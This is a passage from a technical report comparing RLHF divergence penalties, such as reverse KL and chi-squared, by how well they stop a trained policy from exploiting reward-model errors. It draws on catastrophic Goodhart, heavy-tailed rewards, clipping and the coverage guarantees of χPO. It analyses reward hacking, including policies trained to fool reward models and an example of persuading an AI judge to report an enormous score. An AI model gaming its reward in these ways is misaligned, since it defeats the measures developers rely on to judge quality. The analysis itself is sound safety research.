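Because of the exponential in the first formula, reverse KL also has something close to a threshold, but it rises as the response gets rarer. The rare response gets half the probability when R is about β · log(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁹, its share rises from 10% to 90% as R goes from 18.5β to 22.9β. Making the response a thousand times rarer moves this range up by 6.9β.

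*Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the highest value that the objective can reach under reverse KL as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. The overrated response contributes ε · e^(R/β) to that average, and the ordinary ones contribute almost exactly 1. The mistake therefore hardly affects the objective until e^(R/β) gets close to 1/ε, and well beyond that point the overrated response's contribution dominates the average.

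With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, 20.7β is an overrating of about 2.1 points, and a reward model could easily be wrong by that much on text unlike its training data. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so it would have to be overrated by about 134 points to take half the probability. But if the reference flatters the user in 1% of its responses, an overrating of 0.46 points is enough for flattery to take half.

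Under chi-squared, the same one-in-a-billion response would have to be overrated by 50 million points at β = 0.1 to receive half the probability. Its share grows in proportion to the overrating R, so an error of 2.1 points raises it only to about 2 in 100 million.

Huang and colleagues prove general limits of this kind for any number of responses with rewards between 0 and R_max. Their penalty, "mixed" chi-squared, is the sum of the chi-squared and reverse KL divergences. The KL part stops the best policy from setting probabilities to zero, which would break the algebra that lets them train directly on preference pairs as DPO does. In Proposition 4.2, they show that the density ratio under the best policy is at most 1 + R_max/β, up to a constant factor. Under reverse KL alone, the limit is about exp(R_max/β).

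If rewards span 2 points and β is 0.1, the first limit is about 21 and the second about 485 million. Only the chi-squared part lowers the limit, while the KL part keeps every density ratio above roughly exp(−R_max/β).

### Raising the penalty weight

A developer who prefers a bounded penalty could reply that the threshold depends on β, so a larger β solves the problem. For a known largest error it does. Forward KL with β = 3 would hold back any rare response overrated by 2 points. (If errors have no upper limit, no β is large enough.)

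But the same β applies to everything else the policy might learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that unless the reference is already good, a strong penalty limits how good the trained policy can become, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

The size of this drawback varies greatly between penalties. Suppose that on one prompt the reward model overrates a one-in-a-billion response by 2 points, and a developer sets β just high enough to keep that response's probability at or below one in a million. On another prompt, the reference gives two responses 50% each, and one of them really is half a point better. The table shows how much probability the best policy gives the better response at that β, calculated from the optimum condition.

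| Penalty | β needed | Share of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2.00 | 50% |
| Forward KL | 2.00 | 56% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.89 | 59% |
| Squared Hellinger | 2.07 | 62% |
| Reverse KL | 0.29 | 85% |
| Chi-squared | 0.002 | 100% |

With total variation, the policy learns nothing on the second prompt, because the real improvement is smaller than the error that β has to block. With the other three finite-slope penalties, it learns a little. With reverse KL, it learns much more and has the same protection on the first prompt.

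The chi-squared result is not a recommendation to use β = 0.002. With a weight this small, the policy drops one of two common responses over a half-point difference, even if that difference is a mistake. Large errors are less likely on common responses, but small ones are still possible. If a developer raised β a hundredfold, to 0.2, the better response would still get 100% of the probability, and the overrated one would stay at about one in a hundred million.

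Huang and colleagues construct a similar trap with four responses. The reference policy gives half its probability to a safe response with a reward of ½. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. Neither rare response appears in the data with some fixed probability, and the learned reward may then swap their rewards.

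They consider DPO, whose policy in this example is the reverse KL optimum for the learned reward. They show that when the swap occurs and β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO does worse than always giving the safe response, by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. For n = 1,000, that limit is about 0.072. Putting β = 0.05 into their formulas gives a DPO policy with 96% of its probability on the bad response. With mixed chi-squared at the same β, the bad response gets about 0.5% and the safe one 99%.

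A larger β helps reverse KL in this example. The best value, about 0.145, puts 94% of the probability on the safe response, 3% on the bad one and 3% on the fourth. This is tolerable, but still worse than mixed chi-squared at 0.05. The four-response example therefore doesn't rule out every β, and Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend their lower bound to all values of β.

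### Rare mistakes and rare discoveries

None of the formulas above includes the true quality of the rare response. A penalty depends only on probabilities, so it treats an excellent response and a bad one the same if they are equally rare under the reference policy and have the same learned reward.

Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a correct solution earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy then solves the problem 100% of the time under total variation, 99% under squared Hellinger, 90% under forward KL, 2.2% under reverse KL, and about once in 90,000 attempts under chi-squared. These numbers would be the same if the one-in-a-million response were a trick that fooled the grader instead of a correct solution.

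*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) raises this concern about training with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is right. It warns that the divergence term can keep the policy from finding better solutions to queries where the reference struggles. On queries that the reference already handles well, pushing hard for more reward is unnecessary and may do damage. The paper therefore splits the training queries into two groups instead of applying one objective to all.

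This objection matters more when a high score is strong evidence that a rare response is good. If a reliable program has checked the answer, a high score means that the response is good, and a penalty that suppresses it loses a good response. A high score from a reward learned from comparisons is weaker evidence. In the four-response example, the data contain neither rare response, so they give no basis for scoring one above the other. If the learned reward is higher for one by chance, that response has a true reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is ½, exactly what the safe response gives for certain, so a policy that stays with the safe response loses nothing on average. Aouad and colleagues likewise find that moving probability onto unseen responses brings no expected gain.

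Real reward models do generalise, so a high score for an unseen response is often some evidence, though weak, that it is good. Strong resistance can therefore hold back good responses, but it delays the improvement more than it prevents it. Suppose the developer of the problem-solving model makes each trained policy the reference for the next round. Under chi-squared with β = 0.1, the success rate rises about elevenfold per round at first, reaching 16% after five rounds and 100% after six. Under reverse KL, it reaches 99.8% after two. With chi-squared, people have several rounds in which the new response is common enough to appear in samples but doesn't yet dominate, so they can check whether it deserves its score.

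## Which reward errors each penalty can contain

The calculations so far covered a single overrated response with a known error. A real reward model makes errors of many sizes, and the largest may fall on even rarer responses. A policy also needs less probability to exploit a larger error. To raise its average learned reward by 5 points, it has to put 5% of its probability on a response overrated by 100 points, but only 0.5% on one overrated by 1,000. Whether a penalty can prevent a policy from exploiting such errors depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference policy.

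A reward has a light upper tail if the chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−at), with a > 0. It has a heavy upper tail if that chance falls more slowly than every such exponential. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while the lognormal distribution and power laws such as t⁻³ have heavy ones. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its reward has a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

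### A bound that pairs rewards with penalties

The tool for matching tails to penalties is the convex conjugate of the generator,

f*(s) = the largest value of s·u − f(u) over all u ≥ 0.

It follows at once that s·u ≤ f(u) + f*(s) for every s and u. Now let X be any score for responses, set s = X and let u be the density ratio, and average both sides under the reference. The reference average of X·u is the average of X under π, so

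average of X under π ≤ D_f(π||π_ref) + average under π_ref of f*(X).

To bring in the penalty weight, replace X with (r − λ)/β, where r is the learned reward and λ is any constant. Rearranging gives

(average reward under π) − β · D_f ≤ λ + β · (average under π_ref of f*((r − λ)/β)).

The left side is the training objective. If the right side is finite for some λ, no policy can raise the objective above that value. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) proves that the best choice of λ makes the bound exact. So if the right side is infinite for every λ, the objective has no upper limit, and there is no best policy.

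| Penalty | f*(s) | What keeps the objective finite |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | s from −½ to ½, infinite above ½ | reward bounded above |
| Jensen–Shannon | −log(2 − e^s), infinite from log 2 | reward bounded above |
| Squared Hellinger | s/(1 − s), infinite from 1 | reward bounded above |
| Forward KL | −log(1 − s), infinite from 1 | reward bounded above |
| Reverse KL | e^s − 1 | finite average of e^(r/β) |
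| Chi-squared | s + ½s² (−½ below s = −1) | finite variance |

For the first four penalties, the conjugate becomes infinite at the slope at infinity. If the reward has no upper limit, (r − λ)/β exceeds that slope with positive probability, so the right side is infinite for every λ and β. Agrawal and Horel also show that when the slope is finite, any limit on how far the average reward can move must depend on the largest possible reward, not just the variance.

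A reverse KL penalty can contain reward errors only if e^(r/β) has a finite average under the reference. A normally distributed reward satisfies this for every β. A reward with tail e^(−t/b) satisfies it only if β is greater than b, and a heavy-tailed reward never does.

The chi-squared penalty works whenever the reward has finite variance under the reference. Setting λ to the reference's average reward shows that the objective can rise by at most (variance)/(2β). If a policy has divergence D from the reference, its average reward can exceed the reference's by at most √(2 · variance · D). This is the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound.

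Faster-growing generators require even weaker conditions on r. If f grows like u^k with k > 1, its conjugate grows like s^(k/(k−1)), so a generator that grows like u⁴ requires only that r^(4/3) have a finite average. If the density ratio is capped at C, it is enough for r itself to have a finite average, because the average of any non-negative score can rise by at most a factor of C.

### From learned reward to true reward

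The bound also limits how much true reward training can destroy. Call the learned reward minus the true reward the error. As shown earlier, the best policy gains at least β · D_f in learned reward over the reference. Its gain in true reward equals its gain in learned reward minus the rise in average error. The true reward can therefore fall by at most

(rise in average error) − β · D_f,

which is the training objective with the error in place of the reward. The table then applies to the error. Under chi-squared, for example, the loss is at most the variance of the error divided by 2β.

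One reward model at the start of this report had an average squared error of 0.01, all of it from a 10-point mistake on a response with probability 1 in 10,000. With β = 0.1, chi-squared limits the loss of true reward to 0.05, while reverse KL allows a loss of up to 9.1. If the response is truly 8.7 points worse than the others but the reward model scores it 1.3 points better, the best policy under reverse KL gives it 98% of the probability and loses 8.5 points of true reward. The best policy under chi-squared gives it 0.14% and loses about 0.01 points.

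### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues study what happens under a reverse KL penalty when the reward is heavy-tailed. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference with a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive KL budget, some distribution has an average reward above M and a KL divergence within the budget.

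The proof constructs the distribution from a threshold t and a constant c. It scales up the probabilities of all rewards above t by the same factor, so that they total c/t, and scales down the rest. Each unit of probability moved gains at least about t, so the average reward rises by at least about c. The main part of the KL divergence is at most (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the reference's probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. The average reward still rises by at least about c, which can be arbitrarily large.

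Suppose the reward under the reference exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for every t above 1. With c = 5 and t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.5%. The proof shows that the average reward rises by at least about 5, and for this tail it rises by 7.5. The next table gives the penalties for this tail and two others.

| Probability of a reward above t | t | Rise in average reward | Total variation | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
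|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.005 | 0.072 | 12,500 |
| t⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 7.5 | 0.000005 | 0.00014 | 12,500,000 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.005 | 4.97 | about 10⁴²⁹ |
| e^(−t) | 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 0.000005 | 5.00 | over 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| t^(−1.5) | 1,000 | 15 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| t^(−1.5) | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.000005 | 0.00004 | 0.012 |

With the t⁻³ tail, a higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper under reverse KL but more expensive under chi-squared.

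With the exponential tail, reverse KL adds about 1 nat per point of reward, however high the threshold. A penalty weight above 1 therefore makes the shift lower the objective. If the weight is below 1, every such shift raises the objective, which again has no upper limit. Total variation is as small as before because it depends only on the amount of probability moved. The other finite-slope penalties are also 0.005 or less at t = 1,000.

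The chi-squared penalty also fails in the last two rows. For a tail of t^(−a), the penalty in this construction is about ½c² · t^(a−2), which grows with t if a is above 2 and shrinks if a is below 2. The variance of the reward is infinite when a is 2 or less. With a = 1.5, the policy gains 15 points with almost no chi-squared penalty.

Theorem 2 gives the corresponding positive result for reverse KL. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the quantity's average, and that average approaches its value under the reference as the KL divergence goes to zero.

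These two theorems concern distributions of rewards. Theorem 3 extends them to language models, which generate responses one token at a time. Because the reward depends only on the finished text, the construction can multiply the probability of every complete response by one of two factors, depending on whether its reward is above t. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions over responses then equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. The next-token probabilities of the new distribution define a policy that generates each response with its new probability.

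Together, the theorems show that a KL penalty can fail when the true reward has a light tail but errors give the learned reward a heavy one. Some policies then have an enormous learned reward, almost no KL divergence, and a true reward no better than the reference's. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post by the same team, points out that such a policy is hard to recognise from its output because it nearly always behaves like the reference. The policy in the second row of the table produces an extreme response five times in a million.

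The theorems prove that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues stress that many other kinds of policy also score well. Which policy a run reaches depends on the training. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence both grow, in which case the true reward could grow too. But they expect little true reward if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because making rare exploits more extreme then raises the learned reward without increasing the KL divergence.

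### Light tails are not always enough

Theorem 4 describes when a reverse KL penalty works well. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, both terms have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the average true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice. They suggest this may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed.

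The paper gives an example in which the error depends on the true reward. The true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tail is light. Yet selecting for ever higher learned rewards doesn't make the average true reward grow without limit, because almost all the highest scores come from the middle range, where the errors are. The average approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because responses at the top of that range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

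In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern for best-of-n sampling when the true reward is bounded. With independent normal errors, the true reward of the selected response approaches the highest possible value as n grows. With errors that have exponential tails on both sides, it levels off below that value. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average true reward of a random response. If the errors are normal but largest for bad responses, best-of-n can end up worse than choosing at random. This happened in their simulations, including one case with a ranking accuracy of 83%.

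The same thing can happen under reverse KL. If the error at true reward v is normal with variance σ²(v), the best policy multiplies the probability of that level of true reward by a factor proportional to

exp(v/β + σ²(v)/(2β²)).

As β shrinks, the variance term grows faster than the term for true reward. Suppose correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. When β is below 0.28, the policy has a higher ratio of wrong to correct answers than the reference does.

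Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where best-of-n reaches the corresponding point. With normal scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)),

which is about 3,000 samples in this example. The formula is only a rough guide to when the two draw level, and accuracy starts to fall much sooner. If half of the reference's responses are correct, accuracy peaks at around 30 samples.

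The bound on lost true reward, which doesn't assume independence, still holds. For normally distributed errors with variance σ², reverse KL limits the loss to σ²/(2β), the same limit as chi-squared. But this limit grows as the penalty weight β shrinks, so it gives little protection when β is very small.

### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and the evidence was ambiguous.

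They also used the Hill estimator, which estimates 1/a for a tail of t^(−a) from the highest observations. For Starling on random tokens, the estimate was about 0.20 at the higher values. Taken literally, this means a tail of t⁻⁵, which chi-squared could contain but reverse KL could not. However, the authors consider the estimate consistent with a light tail, and random tokens poorly represent a real reference policy. When they scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's rewards were approximately normal. The Hill estimate should settle on a value if the tail is heavy, but for these sequences it did not.

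Random sampling provides little information about the far tail, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences with high rewards. The best one found was the sequence with probability 10⁻⁵⁸² discussed earlier, which had a reward of 2.24. Producing it 1% of the time gives a reverse KL of 13.35 nats. The paper prints the gain in average reward as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that subtraction would give 0.019. The stated result is right if the reference's average reward is −0.3329, which makes the gap 2.57 points. The gain then exceeds the KL penalty only if β is below 0.002. The search was not exhaustive, so better sequences may exist.

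More recent measurements also mostly find light tails on ordinary text:

- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 continuations of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the rewards was irregular, but a normal curve fitted the upper tail closely.
- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that rewards for a single prompt form a mixture of two normal distributions, for all three reward models it used.
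- Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that they need not be normal, though this alone doesn't make their tails heavy.
- *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible one-token response and found a long right tail in every model. This counts all tokens equally, however rarely a language model would give them.

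*Best-of-Tails* also estimates tails, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − reward). A heavy tail in this transformed quantity means that many responses score close to the maximum, not that a few receive enormous rewards.

Samples of this size miss much of the relevant range. A policy that produces only the highest-scoring 1 in 5,000 of the reference's responses has a reverse KL of 8.5 nats. With a larger KL, a policy can produce only responses that score higher than any in a typical sample of 5,000. Gui and colleagues likewise warn that a finite set of responses cannot be used to show that best-of-n will keep improving once n exceeds the size of the set. In their tests on public data, with 32 responses per prompt, failures in the upper tail were rare and all occurred in code generation.

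The tail could also change as models take on other tasks. According to the post on catastrophic Goodhart, tails are likely to be heavier where rewards depend on real-world outcomes. Its examples are financial returns, faults in a physics simulator that produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and a human or AI judge whom the policy persuades to write down an enormous number.

### Training on heavy-tailed rewards

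Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced the failure in a small language model, Pythia 1B. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later, its responses consisted largely of that word, and the learned reward exceeded a billion. They note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

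*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for stronger penalties from the Rényi family. A fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the learned reward finite when reward tails fall roughly like exp(−t^θ), with θ above zero. This covers some heavy tails, but not power laws. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of C^π, the average density ratio under the policy, so limiting it is the same as limiting chi-squared.

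The model trained in the main experiment had 1.5 billion parameters. Raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10, while keeping its sign, made the tail heavier without changing the ranking of responses. A stronger reward model not used in training scored the results. Its scores rose and then collapsed under reverse KL, but usually rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

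In a second experiment, they trained a policy to find token sequences that fool a reward model. This produced a heavy upper tail without any change to the rewards, and the tail was heavier under reverse KL than under Rényi penalties. Reward models that look light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore produce heavy-tailed rewards once a policy optimises against them.

A Rényi divergence of order α is about α times as large as reverse KL when the policy is close to the reference. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, so their order-10 penalty was about ten times as strong as reverse KL even for small changes. The results therefore partly reflect the penalty's strength, not only its shape.

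Their theorem also covers a fixed limit on the divergence, whereas the experiments subtract a penalty. A policy could produce only responses with rewards above t, in the same proportions as the reference. Its density ratios would all be 1/P, where P is again the reference's probability of a reward above t, so its Rényi divergence of every order would be log(1/P). When the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the reward eventually outgrows the penalty for any β. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about 1/(2P), which grows much faster than t. Taking the logarithm doesn't change what a fixed limit can enforce, but it stops a penalty from containing heavy-tailed rewards.

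### Clipping the reward

One simple remedy is to limit the reward, for example by replacing every score above 1 with 1 and every score below −1 with −1. The post on catastrophic Goodhart recommends either this or a cap on how much likelier any action may become. With a bounded reward, the objective is finite for every penalty in the table, and a tiny shift of probability can no longer produce a huge gain. In the t⁻³ example, if rewards are clipped to a range of 10 points, moving 0.5% of the probability can raise the average reward by at most 0.05.

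The remaining loss is at most the range of the true reward times the probability moved. If true rewards span 2 points and the policy moves all its probability, the loss can be 2 points. How much probability moves still depends on the penalty. Suppose a bad one-in-a-billion response scores 1, everything else scores −1, and β is 0.1. The policy that maximizes penalized reward gives the bad response all its probability under total variation, 95% under forward KL, 33% under reverse KL and 0.000002% under chi-squared.

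Clipping helps much more if ordinary good responses also reach the upper limit. For every penalty here except total variation, the best policy's density ratio depends only on the reward, so all responses at the limit become more common by the same factor. If 1% of the reference's responses reach the limit, that factor is at most 100, and a bad response with probability 10⁻⁹ can rise to at most 10⁻⁷. Under total variation, all ways of dividing the added probability among responses at the limit score equally, so the best policy may put all of it on the bad one. With such a low limit, however, training can no longer distinguish a good response from an excellent one.

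A smooth, strictly increasing transformation that maps rewards into a fixed range also limits the gains in penalised training. It doesn't help best-of-n sampling because, as Gui and colleagues note, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which such a transformation preserves.

Clipping the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so with a clipped reward the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

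## What coverage guarantees need from the penalty

The bounds so far took the reward model's errors as given. In practice, the errors come from having a limited number of comparisons, and they shrink as annotators label more. How much data a developer needs depends on how well the reference's responses cover the policy that training produces. A penalty can keep training away from poorly covered policies, but only some penalties do this well enough for us to prove a useful guarantee.

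### Covering one policy or all of them

The coverage coefficient C^π is the average density ratio under π, and equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. It is 1 for the reference. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is 1/p, where p is the reference's probability of that response. The coefficient is therefore 2 for a response the reference gives half the time, and a billion for one it gives once in a billion samples. As a rule of thumb, n samples from the reference are about as useful as n/C^π samples from π.

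Coverage guarantees bound the loss, which is the average true reward of another policy π* minus that of the trained policy. An all-policy guarantee bounds it using the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the learner might choose. Maximising the learned reward without a penalty already has such a guarantee. For language models, however, the bound is too large to be useful, because some responses have probabilities of 10⁻⁵⁰ or less, which makes the largest coefficient at least 10⁵⁰.

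A single-policy guarantee depends only on C^π*, the coefficient of the policy one wants to match, so it holds even if the data cover everything else badly. Since the reference has a coefficient of 1, the trained policy can't end up much worse than the reference, given enough data. Huang and colleagues therefore take such a guarantee to show that a method is robust to overoptimization. The guarantee doesn't ensure that training will find the best response. If that response has a probability of one in a million, its coefficient is a million, and the guarantee requires correspondingly more data.

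### How reward error carries over to a new policy

Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward, and let v be the average of e² under the reference. More comparisons make v smaller, but the trained policy gives different responses, so we need the average error under π. Weighting by the density ratio u turns this into an average under the reference:

average of |e| under π = average under π_ref of u·|e|.

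By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the square root of (average of u²) times (average of e²). The average of u² under the reference is C^π, so

average of |e| under π ≤ √(C^π · v).

The earlier reward model had v = 0.01, and its only error was 10 points on a response with probability 1 in 10,000. A policy that always gives this response has a coefficient of 10,000, so the bound is 10 points, which equals its actual error. For any policy with a coefficient of 2, the bound is 0.14 points.

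Huang and colleagues prove a version of this lemma for comparisons, which reveal only differences between rewards. They apply it to the error in the reward gap between a response from π and one from the reference.

The other divergences can't replace C^π in the lemma. For a policy that puts 10% of its probability on a rare set, √C^π rises from 3.3 to about 3,200 as the set's reference probability falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. Over the same range, reverse KL rises less than fivefold, and total variation and Jensen–Shannon hardly change.

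### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build on this lemma with a training method called chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. Like DPO, it trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Both methods rearrange the condition for the best policy, β · f′(u) = r − λ, to get the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, r = β · f′(u) + λ. The constant λ cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula.

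For reverse KL, the implied reward is β · log u, and this gives DPO. χPO replaces log u with

u + log u,

which is the slope of ½(u − 1)² + u log u, the generator of mixed chi-squared. The logarithm comes from the KL part, which keeps every probability positive so that each response has an implied reward. The weight on the KL part can be arbitrarily small, and the guarantee has the same form. χPO also clips the implied reward gaps to at most 2R_max in either direction, where true rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

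Because u grows much faster than log u, a large reward gap requires a far smaller density ratio than it does under DPO.

Theorem 3.1 makes three main assumptions:

- The reference policy generated the compared responses, and annotators chose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The set of policies that the model can represent, Π, contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
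- No policy in Π implies a reward gap larger than V_max between two responses to a prompt.

Write L for the logarithm of the number of policies in Π divided by the allowed probability of failure, and let

A = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(L/n).

Then, up to constant factors, the loss satisfies

loss ≤ A · √C^π* + β · C^π* + A²/β

for every π* at once. With β proportional to A/√C^π*, the loss is at most 68 · A · √C^π*. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and matching a policy with twice the coverage coefficient takes twice as many.

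The theorem is useful for this scaling but not for its absolute numbers. If R_max is 1, V_max is 2 and C^π* is 2, it guarantees a loss below 0.1 only when n exceeds about 200 million times L. Part of the reason n must be so large is the factor e^(2R_max), which comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than another, annotators almost always choose it, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate from their choices.

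The best β also depends on C^π*, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β proportional to 1/√n works for all π* but replaces √C^π* with C^π* in the bound. Huang and colleagues prove that in one common setting a single β achieves the better rate for every π*, though they don't know how to find it from data.

The third assumption limits every density ratio in Π to roughly V_max/β. Huang and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the best policy under mixed chi-squared already obeys a similar limit, so a developer could discard any policy that breaks the limit without losing the target. With DPO, doing so could discard the target policy, which can have exponentially large ratios.

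### Where the penalty cancels the error

The central step of the proof is easiest to see with a separate reward model and a pure chi-squared penalty. The trained policy π̂ maximises learned reward minus penalty, so it scores at least as well on this objective as π*. Writing each learned reward as true reward plus error and rearranging gives

loss ≤ (error against π*) + β · D(π*) + (error in favour of π̂) − β · D(π̂),

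where D is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. The first two terms depend on π*, which is well covered. The third is the dangerous one. Training chose π̂ for its high learned reward, so π̂ may favour exactly the responses that the reward model overrates, and its coefficient may be enormous.

By the lemma, the third term is at most √(C^π̂ · v). The fourth subtracts β · (C^π̂ − 1)/2. Because a square root grows more slowly than a straight line, the penalty wins when C^π̂ is large, and for every possible value

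√(C^π̂ · v) − (β/2) · C^π̂ ≤ v/(2β).

The coefficient of the trained policy has disappeared. What remains is

loss ≤ √(C^π* · v) + (β/2) · C^π* + v/(2β),

and choosing β = √(v/C^π*) makes this 2√(C^π* · v). A larger β raises the middle term, because the penalty then holds the policy back from π*. A smaller β raises the last term, which comes from overoptimization.

χPO has no separate reward model, but Huang and colleagues prove that its policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implied reward, so the same argument applies. One detail in their proof needs a correction. They take reverse KL to be no larger than chi-squared, which isn't always true with the factor of ½. A policy that always gives one of two equally likely responses has a reverse KL of 0.69 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.50. Reverse KL is never more than twice chi-squared, though, and using this instead changes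 only the constants. The figure of 68 still holds if β is half the value they suggest.

### The same step with other penalties

Suppose the reward model overrates a set of responses by one point and is otherwise right, and the set has a reference probability of one in a million. Then v is also one in a million. With β = 0.05, the maximum of (error − β · penalty) over all policies is about 0.00001 under chi-squared, 0.31 under reverse KL, 0.93 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.95 under total variation. The last two penalties barely reduce the one-point error, because moving all of a policy's probability onto the overrated set gives a total variation of only 1 or a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 1.39.

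Under reverse KL, raising β well above 1/log(1/v), which is 0.072 here, makes the remaining harm small if errors are at most one point. But v shrinks roughly like 1/n, so β and the term β · D(π*) can shrink only like 1/log n. Reverse KL can therefore match a well-covered policy eventually, but the loss may fall only like 1/log n. Halving it could then require squaring the number of comparisons, whereas chi-squared needs four times as many. For total variation and Jensen–Shannon, β has to stay above a fixed multiple of the largest error, so it can't approach zero even with more data.

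*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also concludes that KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, because KL's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The paper adds that the difference is small if the class contains only policies close to the reference.

Penalties that grow more slowly than chi-squared can still work. Huang and colleagues say that their method extends to generators f that grow like u^k with k between 1 and 2, though with a slower convergence rate, but they don't write out the analysis. If errors are bounded, replacing Cauchy–Schwarz with Hölder's inequality shows that the loss falls like n^(−(k−1)/k). For k = 2 this is the usual 1/√n. For k = 1.25 it is n^(−1/5), so halving the loss takes 32 times as much data.

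A bounded penalty can work too, if its bound is high enough. Huang and colleagues analyse a second method that fits a reward model first and then penalises the average under π of

π / (π_ref + κπ),

where κ is a small positive number. With κ = 0 this is C^π, which is chi-squared up to a shift and scale. With a positive κ it can't exceed 1/κ. They introduce this cap because they estimate the penalty from a limited sample of prompts, where a few huge density ratios could ruin the estimate. For any κ up to β/(8R_max), the method keeps its single-policy guarantee and no longer depends on V_max.

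This cap does no harm because the reward threshold stays above any error within the reward range. The penalty's slope at infinity is about 1/κ, which is at least 8R_max/β, and multiplying by β gives a threshold of at least about eight times that range. Total variation also has a threshold above the reward range if β is large enough, but then it blocks every real improvement too. The capped chi-squared penalty has a small slope near u = 1 and becomes steep only at large ratios.

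### Four responses under every penalty

In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, the safe response again has a reward of ½. Two rare responses, one good and one bad, each have probability 1/(2n) under the reference, and their rewards are swapped in the learned reward function. This can happen when neither appears among the n comparisons, which happens with probability (1 − 1/n)^(2n), or about 13.5% when n is large.

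The good response has a coefficient of 2n, so a single-policy guarantee doesn't require the learner to match it. But the safe response has a coefficient of 2, so a robust method should come close to its reward. The table gives each penalty's loss relative to always choosing the safe response, using the best β for that penalty. The reference loses about 0.25.

| Penalty | Best β | Loss when n is large |
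|---|---|---|
| Total variation | any above ½ | 0.25 |
| Forward KL | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Reverse KL | 1/log n | about 1/√n |
| Mixed chi-squared | about 1/(2 log n) | roughly (log n)/(4n) |
| Chi-squared | ¼ | about 1/n |

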